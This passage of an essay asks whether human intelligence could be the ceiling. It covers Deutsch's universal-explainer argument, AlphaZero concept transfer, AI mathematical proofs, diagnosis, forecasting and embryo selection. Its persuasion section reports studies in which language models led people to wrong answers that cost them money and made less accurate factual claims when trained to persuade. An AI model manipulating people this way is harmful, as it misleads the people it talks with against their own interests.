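The second step also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Deutsch believes that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have adequate hardware and still can't understand quantum mechanics, so the argument depends entirely on the software in step 4. Defenders of that step point out that humans invented the rules of a universal computer and can learn to follow them, while nobody can teach an ant to do so. They think that language and abstract symbols were a change in kind, that no further change of this sort will follow, and that a person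 can write down any concept too large for working memory.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Turing's mathematics doesn't support it. He proved that universal computers exist, but nobody has defined a universal explainer precisely enough to attempt a similar proof. The analogy is also loose, because a computer runs programs that somebody gives it, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation.

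Patel asked whether the claim holds even for all humans. In an American literacy survey, 21% to 24% of adults were at the lowest level and couldn't, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that brain defects could not explain so large a share, so the difference must lie in what people have learned and wanted to learn. He gave the example of some of his relatives, who had to migrate and soon spoke languages they had never meant to learn. Patel was not persuaded, and cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain the similarity.

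Deutsch could be right, but his position is hard to test because he can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of motivation or preparation. If some healthy adults could never learn calculus from any teacher, then either not all humans are universal explainers or the ability comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, another mind might have more of it than the most capable person.

### In principle and in a lifetime

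Even if Deutsch is right that people can follow any explanation given unlimited time and paper, a lifetime may be too short for some explanations. Imagine that a machine proves a theorem in 5 million pages and that nobody can find a shorter proof. A mathematician who absorbed two pages of difficult new material every working day would get through about 500 a year, so the proof would take 10,000 years, or 200 careers of 50 years each. A machine that read a million times faster would need less than four days.

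Two hundred mathematicians could split up the proof and finish reading it in 50 years, but each would have read only 0.5% of it. Something like this has already happened with the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, notes in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the proof of the classification covers thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians may understand it as a group even though no single one does.

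Sharing works less well when the parts of a problem can't be separated. In a design with 10,000 components, any two of which might affect each other, there are about 50 million pairs to check. An engineer who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would take more than 400 years. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take about 1.4 million years. Engineers avoid this by building things from modules that interact in only a few ways. A mind with a much larger working memory wouldn't need to use modules, and its best designs might not have any simple description in terms of them.

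Some truths have no short proof within a given system of axioms. In any standard, consistent system for arithmetic, a method developed by the logician Kurt Gödel can be used to construct a sentence that means "this sentence has no proof in this system shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If the sentence had a shorter proof, the system could check that proof and so refute the sentence, which would make the system inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. The system can also prove it, by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof, but any proof of it has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms.

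The reader has just followed a one-paragraph proof of the same sentence. We can keep the proof that short by reasoning about the system from outside, with the extra assumption that the system is consistent. So people can understand a result even when a machine's proof of it is very long, provided someone finds a point of view that allows a short explanation.

Working through a calculation is also different from understanding it. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which produces numbers far too large to write out, but would have no sense of what the result meant. Another commenter imagines teaching a kindergarten child to shuffle the symbols of formal logic. The child could carry out every step but wouldn't know what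 the steps were for, and couldn't work out a step they had forgotten. Deutsch also distinguishes computing from understanding, which is why he needs step 4. Paper and patience therefore guarantee only that a person can do the computing.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think humans could never understand certain ideas, even with unlimited time. Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. In 1989 he argued that we are closed to the link between brain and consciousness. We observe experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by examining brains. McGinn thinks that neither method, nor any theory we could build from what they reveal, will give us the concept that connects the two. He considers the link entirely natural, so a differently built mind might find it easy to understand.

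The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which we may never understand. A rat can learn a complicated maze, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky expects humans to have similar gaps because our minds are biological too. Children learn a language quickly from scattered examples because they start with strong innate expectations about what languages are like. Expectations that make some things easy to learn should make others difficult or impossible.

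Unlike rats, humans can use symbols to reason about things well beyond what they can imagine. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges and prove theorems about it. Symbols also let people develop quantum mechanics, though nothing in our ancestors' lives required it. Instruments and teamwork extend understanding further, and they work well when an idea is too long or too detailed for one person. They are a weaker answer to McGinn, because a thousand people who all lack the same concept may gain nothing by working together.

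It is hard to find evidence for either side by introspection. Another comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there is something humans can't think of, then humans can't think of it. Our failure to name an idea that no human could understand therefore does little to show that none exists. A better test is to find a mind that already surpasses us at something and see whether people can learn what it knows.

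### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a test of this kind. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The 2023 version of the paper names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

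The researchers found the concepts in three stages:

1. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior sequences that it had also examined. They then looked for a pattern of activity in its neural network that was consistently stronger in the preferred sequence. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They used examples of each concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, and kept only concepts that this student could learn. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
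3. They kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than they fitted human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

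| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later, though the detour looks pointless. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the calculations, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to two of four new ones.

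The lessons didn't always work. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but missed a later one by rejecting a pawn advance that seemed to let the opponent stay ahead in material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space than to material. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

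The result is encouraging for Deutsch, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. A more basic limitation is that they tested only concepts that another program had learned from examples, so the experiment was not designed to find an idea that humans can't grasp. The 97.6% figure is also not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans can't understand, because the researchers expected many of the candidate concepts to be familiar already or to apply to only one position. The grandmasters also missed more than half of the final puzzles. More study time might have helped, but even a player who understood every concept couldn't calculate as far ahead as AlphaZero does.

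### Understanding a machine's mathematics

A result in mathematics provided a less controlled test with much harder material. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to move the points of a space around. It implied that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample using proof-checking software.

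The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the counterexample the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Checking it takes only a short calculation, which includes confirming that three different points all move to the same place. But Tao wrote that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle", since more than a thousand coefficients that could have spoiled it all turn out to be zero. The calculation proves that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why.

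Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao reworked it to rely less on specialised theory. The main idea is to multiply a linear polynomial, such as *x* − 1, by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so nobody can tell from the product alone which of three pairs it came from. But someone who knows roughly which pair it was can recover it exactly, as long as the two polynomials have no root in common, because a small change to a polynomial moves its roots only slightly. The multiplication is therefore reversible nearby but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

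The pairs of polynomials make up a space with too many dimensions, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. The right slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but does not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, used another approach to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction produces those numbers, though one of its steps still seems lucky.

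A formula that looked inexplicable had a mostly satisfying explanation within about a day. Tao had help, including from an AI chatbot that he used to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. The episode shows how tools and colleagues extend human understanding, but because the discovery fits on a few lines and has a short explanation, we can learn little from it about results whose shortest explanation is enormous.

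Even if every new result has an explanation people can follow, results may arrive faster than people can absorb them. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, released a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but see solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to go through a long process of talks, discussion and simplification, and ideally ended up in a textbook for students. The medallists object that AI solutions often appear in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new methods. They warn that AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

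Their worry is about pace, and it would apply even if humans could understand every idea. If machines produced 1,000 pages of worthwhile mathematics a day and mathematicians could digest 100, the backlog would grow by 900 pages a day, even if every page were clear. After ten years, it would exceed 3 million pages.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this would matter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replies that some mathematicians, including him, are not mainly after conceptual understanding, and that others value solving problems most. He agrees that people learn a great deal by working on a problem themselves. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the patterns he found while trying helped him understand later lessons much better. Nguyen is more relaxed about this. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret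 what an AI system produces, and points out that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand. This is sensible, but it means people can depend on results that none of them understands.

### What universality would rule out

If Deutsch is right, a person with unlimited time, memory and patience could eventually grasp any explanation that another mind could have. No mind could then be to us as we are to ants, if that comparison means we could never understand its thoughts. Deutsch's view would not rule out quality superintelligence, because Bostrom defines that by what humans cannot do in practice. A mind whose everyday plans took a person 10,000 years to follow would meet his definition, even if a person could understand every plan in principle.

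Universality also doesn't limit how fast another mind could work, how much it could consider at once or how few mistakes it might make. Reliability matters because small error rates add up over a long argument. Someone who gets one step in a hundred wrong has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A machine that gets one step in a million wrong would succeed 99.9% of the time. If the person checked the whole argument three times, and each check caught nine out of ten remaining errors, the chance of a flawless argument would rise to about 99%, but the work would take up to four times as long.

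## Where have machines passed the best humans, and where might humans be near the ceiling?

Contests between people and machines test whether human intelligence is the most advanced possible, and they do so more directly than arguments about brains, physics or universality. If a machine far outperforms the best people at a task, human performance was not the ceiling for that task. A machine's loss is much weaker evidence that people are at the ceiling, because the machine may be a poor one. Each contest covers only one task, but the question is about general ability, so the range of tasks machines have won matters as much as the margin.

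### Chess and Go

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, by two games to one with three draws. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating any person has held, 2,882, in 2014. The best programs are now rated around 3,600 on lists compiled from games between computers. If the two scales matched, a lead of 700 points would mean odds of about 56 to one in the program's favor. They don't match exactly, because top programs hardly ever play rated games against people, but handicap games also suggest a large gap. A version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

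This refutes the living-human version of the claim for chess, and very probably the possible-human version too. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2,785 in 1972 and Kasparov's at 2,851 in 1999, and the peak ratings of the best players across half a century are within about 100 points of each other. Luckier genes and training might produce someone better than Carlsen, but are very unlikely to produce someone 700 points better.

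Teamwork doesn't seem to close the gap either. In 1999 Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people on the internet. They had a day for each move, advice from grandmasters and the computers of the time, but he won in 62 moves. A crowd's size helps little in chess because the work of analyzing a position is hard to divide among people.

Before strong Go programs existed, a common guess was that a perfect player could give the best professionals a head start of three or four stones. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Two years later the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and still won. The old guess may therefore have been about right, though nobody knows how far today's programs are from perfect play.

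The professionals were less accurate about which moves were good. Go programs often invade a corner very early. Teachers used to discourage this, but professionals soon adopted the move. After an AlphaGo version won 60 online games in a row against leading players, Ke Jie said that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go.

Programs do not need centuries of human experience to surpass the best players. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on a very large number of processors. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

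Players built up human knowledge of Go together over more than two thousand years, so the defeat also counts against the civilisation version, though only for this game. But a program that is better than humans on average can still have a serious blind spot. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. He encircled its stones using a method that another program had found by searching for weaknesses.

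### The mathematical results of 2026

A machine's success in mathematics is harder to dismiss as calculation than its success in chess or Go. Those games have fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, while solving a mathematical problem often requires inventing concepts as well as using them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

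The first of the year's famous results came in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, a point away from the edges has four neighbours at a distance of one step. It has 12 at a distance of five steps, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows slanting directions too. Shrinking the grid until five steps equal one unit therefore gives about three times as many pairs. Larger grids allow still better choices of distance, but the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

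An OpenAI model found arrangements that do, which disproved the conjecture. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) describes the result as correct but a challenge to how mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026), quotes Timothy Gowers as saying that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The report also suggests why people had missed the answer. Most mathematicians believed Erdős was right and were trying to prove his conjecture. The model also combined algebraic number theory with discrete geometry, two fields that few people know equally well.

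Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, thought the model succeeded because it kept exploring directions that a person would have dropped as not worth more time. He also stressed that people took part throughout the research. If Bloom is right, the model succeeded through persistent, broad searching, which is a real intellectual advantage but doesn't show that it produced an idea no mathematician could have had.

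OpenAI then published results in bulk from an unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 papers in the release of 6 October. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". Three days later, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, ran the headline "Cracks appear in OpenAI's wall of proofs". The results with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, are therefore the strongest evidence here.

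The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is one of them. Waves can focus intensely at one moment, but the conjecture implies that such focusing can't last and that the wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment. It also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had been working through the cases by dimension. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The key to the model's proof was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October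 and a Lean version of it the next day.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the announcement of 26 October, also reports that a machine disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption about logic puzzles mentioned earlier. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, and Lean has checked the disproof. OpenAI asked three experts to lead the effort to explain the result, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis. The result means that experts had misjudged where the limit on computation lay.

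### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, stated in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, and the true number is only 38,263 smaller. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which for a trillion is a million.

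Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A proof that passes one check can still be wrong, because the checker could be faulty or the code could prove a different statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day. They ran several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. They also used two tools to compare the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

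The proof is therefore correct, but it is harder to say who deserves the credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes how the work was divided. Alpöge found a way to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then steered the work to a comparable situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He expected other mathematicians to be astonished by one of Claude's proposals, which was to link a chain of mathematical transformations whose length grew with the square root of the problem's size.

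The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work over months. That is a fair objection to treating this proof as a contest between people and machines. Still, mathematicians without such a machine had failed for 167 years, so Claude must have supplied something important. Local smoothing is a clearer test of what a machine can do by itself, since OpenAI presents that proof as the work of its models.

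People might also have proved the hypothesis before long. Mowshowitz mentions that Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript taking a different approach, though by his own account it has problems and is far from ready. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that mathematicians cannot yet follow it. Alpöge thinks most of its length is unnecessary.

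### Finding the ceiling for an algorithm

On 24 November OpenAI released two results that show exactly where a ceiling lies. One concerns the Fourier transform, the calculation every mobile phone and MRI scanner uses to separate a signal into its frequencies. Doing it directly for *N* samples takes about *N*² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which needs about *N* log *N*. For a million samples, that reduces a trillion operations to about 20 million.

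Nobody knew whether a method better than the fast Fourier transform (FFT) existed. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the answer for the standard theoretical model, a circuit in which each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. OpenAI proved that about *N* times the square root of log *N* gates are enough to compute the transform, ignoring smaller factors, and that no circuit can use substantially fewer. The proof checker Lean has verified both parts. A blogger rebuilt the formal proof on a home computer and, as a test, changed the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, and Lean rejected the altered theorem.

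Maier points out that the saving over the FFT is small in practice. With a million samples, the number of gates would fall from about 20 million to 4.5 million, since the square root of 20 is roughly 4.5. Even a perfect program would be only four or five times faster, and constant factors could remove that gain. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice, so engineers will keep using the FFT. By this measure, two people in 1965 came close to the best that any mind could do at the sizes most users need, and a superintelligence would have to build faster hardware to make Fourier transforms much faster.

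The other result concerns multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations for tables with *n* rows and columns. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and people had lowered it to about 2.37 before OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October. The November paper proves that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. They had overestimated the room for improvement, while believers in the Exponential Time Hypothesis had underestimated it. Expert opinion about the distance to a ceiling seems unreliable in both directions.

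These mathematical results refute the living-human version for at least part of mathematics, since machines solved problems that the best living specialists had tried and failed to solve. They also count against the civilisation version, because the problems had been open to the whole profession, with its libraries and conferences, for several decades. People might eventually have solved them, but that would save only a version of the claim that gives humanity much more time than the machine.

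A better reply is that the comparison is selective. OpenAI published the problems its models solved, but the public doesn't know how many others the models attempted. Human mathematicians may also still be better at choosing which questions are worth asking, which a list of solved problems can't measure. A comparison with the best possible human is hard to test too, because nobody knows what a mathematician with luckier genes than von Neumann would prove in 50 years of work with modern training.

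### Diagnosis

Medicine tests a different mixture of abilities, because a doctor has to decide what information to gather before interpreting it. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that manages this whole process. The system and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, starting with limited information, then asking questions, ordering tests and giving a diagnosis.

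| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In an earlier Microsoft experiment, in 2025, physicians could not look anything up and averaged 20% on the journal's cases. Critics reasonably objected that no doctor works like that. Reference materials seem to help, but a gap of 47 percentage points remains. The emergency cases answer another objection, that the journal prints rare diseases that a system with a vast memory is bound to recognise more often.

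The physicians were generalists, though, and hospitals send the hardest cases to specialists, who consult one another. The study therefore doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than the best living diagnosticians, let alone a hospital, and it doesn't refute any of the three versions of the claim. It does show that the ceiling on the journal's cases is at least 83%, because one system diagnosed that share correctly. The information needed to diagnose those cases was available, so impossible cases don't explain why the physicians scored only 36%. A simulated patient is easier to diagnose than a real one, who may forget a symptom or refuse a test.

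### Forecasting and irreducible error

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are relatively few real-world tasks where human limitations let machines pull far ahead, as they have in chess, and that people are already near the ceiling on others. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

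Their argument about forecasting depends on irreducible error, which is the error that remains however well one reasons. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. A forecaster gives a probability of heads before each toss and receives a penalty, called a Brier score, equal to the square of the error. Someone who forecasts 60% has a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 when the coin lands heads and 0.6² = 0.36 when it lands tails. The average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average penalty is

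*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The second part is the forecaster's own error, and a perfect forecaster reduces it to zero. The first part comes from the coin.

| Forecast for heads | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% (knows nothing about the coin) | 0.2500 |
| 55% | 0.2425 |
| 60% (knows the coin perfectly) | 0.2400 |
| 100% (overconfident) | 0.4000 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin scores only 0.01 worse than one who knows it perfectly. If elections resemble this coin, a good human forecaster may already be so close to the limit that no mind could do noticeably better.

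But whether an error is irreducible depends on what information the forecaster has. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands the same way up every time. Someone who knows how the machine is set can predict the result instead of giving it a 60% chance. A mind that read every local newspaper, or noticed a pattern in thousands of past elections, might likewise predict some of what looks like noise. We can't tell from people's performance alone how much of the error in political forecasts could be removed this way.

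A small gap in scores can also matter a lot in practice. Someone who knows that the coin favours heads can bet on heads at even odds and expect to gain 20 cents per dollar staked, even though their forecasts score only 0.01 better than those of someone who thinks it is fair. So even if the ceiling on accuracy is low, the mind that gets closest to it can have a large practical advantage.

Forecasting tournaments had not contradicted Narayanan and Kapoor by late 2025. ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. If the superforecasters' probabilities were exactly right, the gap of 0.02 would mean that the model's were typically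 off by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. Professional forecasters also clearly beat the best programs in a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025.

GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about models released since. The institute calculated that, if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. The prediction is that machines will not get meaningfully ahead, so it would be falsified if models passed the superforecasters and kept improving, but not if they only matched them. If models levelled off at about the superforecasters' score, that would be real evidence that people were already near the ceiling in forecasting.

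In that case, all three versions of the human-maximum claim would be true of short-term political forecasting. But the reason would be noise in the world, and noise in elections doesn't affect how good a mind could be at proving theorems.

### Persuasion

Another reason persuasion may have a low ceiling is that people resist it. They know that salespeople and politicians want something from them, and no argument is guaranteed to work on someone who has decided not to listen. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their prediction to persuading people against their own interests, where resistance should be strongest.

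Philipp Schoenegger and his collaborators ran a similar test in 2025 with more than 1,200 people. Some answered quiz questions for money while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers went along with the model about 68% of the time and with human persuaders about 60%. The model was also better at leading people to wrong answers, which reduced their earnings.

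That is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't strong. The prediction concerns trained people, and the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no training. Convincing someone to hand over their savings is also much harder than persuading them on a quiz question, where bad advice does little harm and most people have no reason to distrust an opponent.

A much larger experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and his collaborators, published in *Science* in December 2025, offers evidence on whether machines have stopped getting more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, which tended to be less accurate. The experiment didn't include human experts, so it can't show whether they or the models persuade better,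 but it suggests that ordinary models were still some way below whatever limit human resistance sets.

A machine also has an advantage in scale, because it can hold a million conversations at once. Even if no mind could be much more persuasive than a skilled person in a single conversation, a system that matched that person in all of those conversations would have far more influence. The living-human version could then be true of persuasion as a skill, even if one machine changed more minds than any person ever had.

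### Tasks that ordinary people still do better

The same models that solve famous problems sometimes fail at questions most adults find easy. Google researchers published 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026. They built the test from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so it focuses on weaknesses and does not represent everyday tasks.

The five best of the 18 models the researchers tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question. For comparison, someone with an independent 97% chance of getting each try right would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. Occasional errors matter little in conversation but a great deal when a machine must do the same simple job all day without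 supervision.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with written ones, probably because reasoning can't recover a detail that a model has misread. The researchers conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can do.

This uneven performance would be expected under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of strange intelligence. Because of it, we can't refute the living-human version in the simplest way, by pointing to one existing machine that is far more intelligent than any person overall.

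An exam like this also can't measure how far a mind could surpass ours, because the highest possible score is 100%. On exams where ordinary people already score close to that, even an advanced intelligence could score only slightly higher.

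## Could people be made far more intelligent than anyone alive?

A person far more intelligent than anyone now alive would refute the claim that living humans have the most advanced intelligence possible. Proposals for producing such a person range from embryo selection to copying a brain into a computer. Clinics already offer embryo selection, but its effect on intelligence is small.

### Choosing among embryos

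No single gene makes much difference to intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, and people differ partly because they inherit different combinations of them. Embryo selection works as follows:

1. Researchers compare the genomes and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people, and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the score on average.
2. A couple has in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. A typical cycle gives about five usable embryos.
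3. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and adds up the estimated effects of the variants. Geneticists call the total a polygenic score.
4. Doctors implant the embryo with the highest score.

The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

expected gain = E(*n*) × *s*.

- **E(*n*)** is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos it is about 1.54.
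- ***s*** is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among sibling embryos, which measures how widely their predictions spread around the family average.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Only about half of the variance in polygenic scores occurs within families, so the standard deviation of siblings' scores is about 0.71 times (the square root of a half) that of scores in the whole population. If a difference of one standard deviation in score between siblings goes with a difference of *r* standard deviations in intelligence, then *s* = 15 × 0.71 × *r*.

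Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a blog post on a paper of the same name, gives a current estimate of *r* of about 0.45. The researchers found this by testing a new score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 American pairs. This makes *s* about 4.8 points, and the gain from ten embryos 1.54 × 4.8, or about 7 points. An average couple could expect a child with an IQ of 107 instead of 100, a score that about three people in ten already exceed.

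Earlier estimates look very different, but they come from the same formula with better or worse scores.

| Embryos | E(*n*) | 2019 score (*s* = 2.2) | 2026 score (*s* = 4.8) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumed score (*s* = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 15.6 | 24.3 |

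Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the most optimistic of these estimates in 2014. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, explains that they assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings. A score would have to account for half of all differences in IQ to reach that figure. Even so, the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) shows that they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

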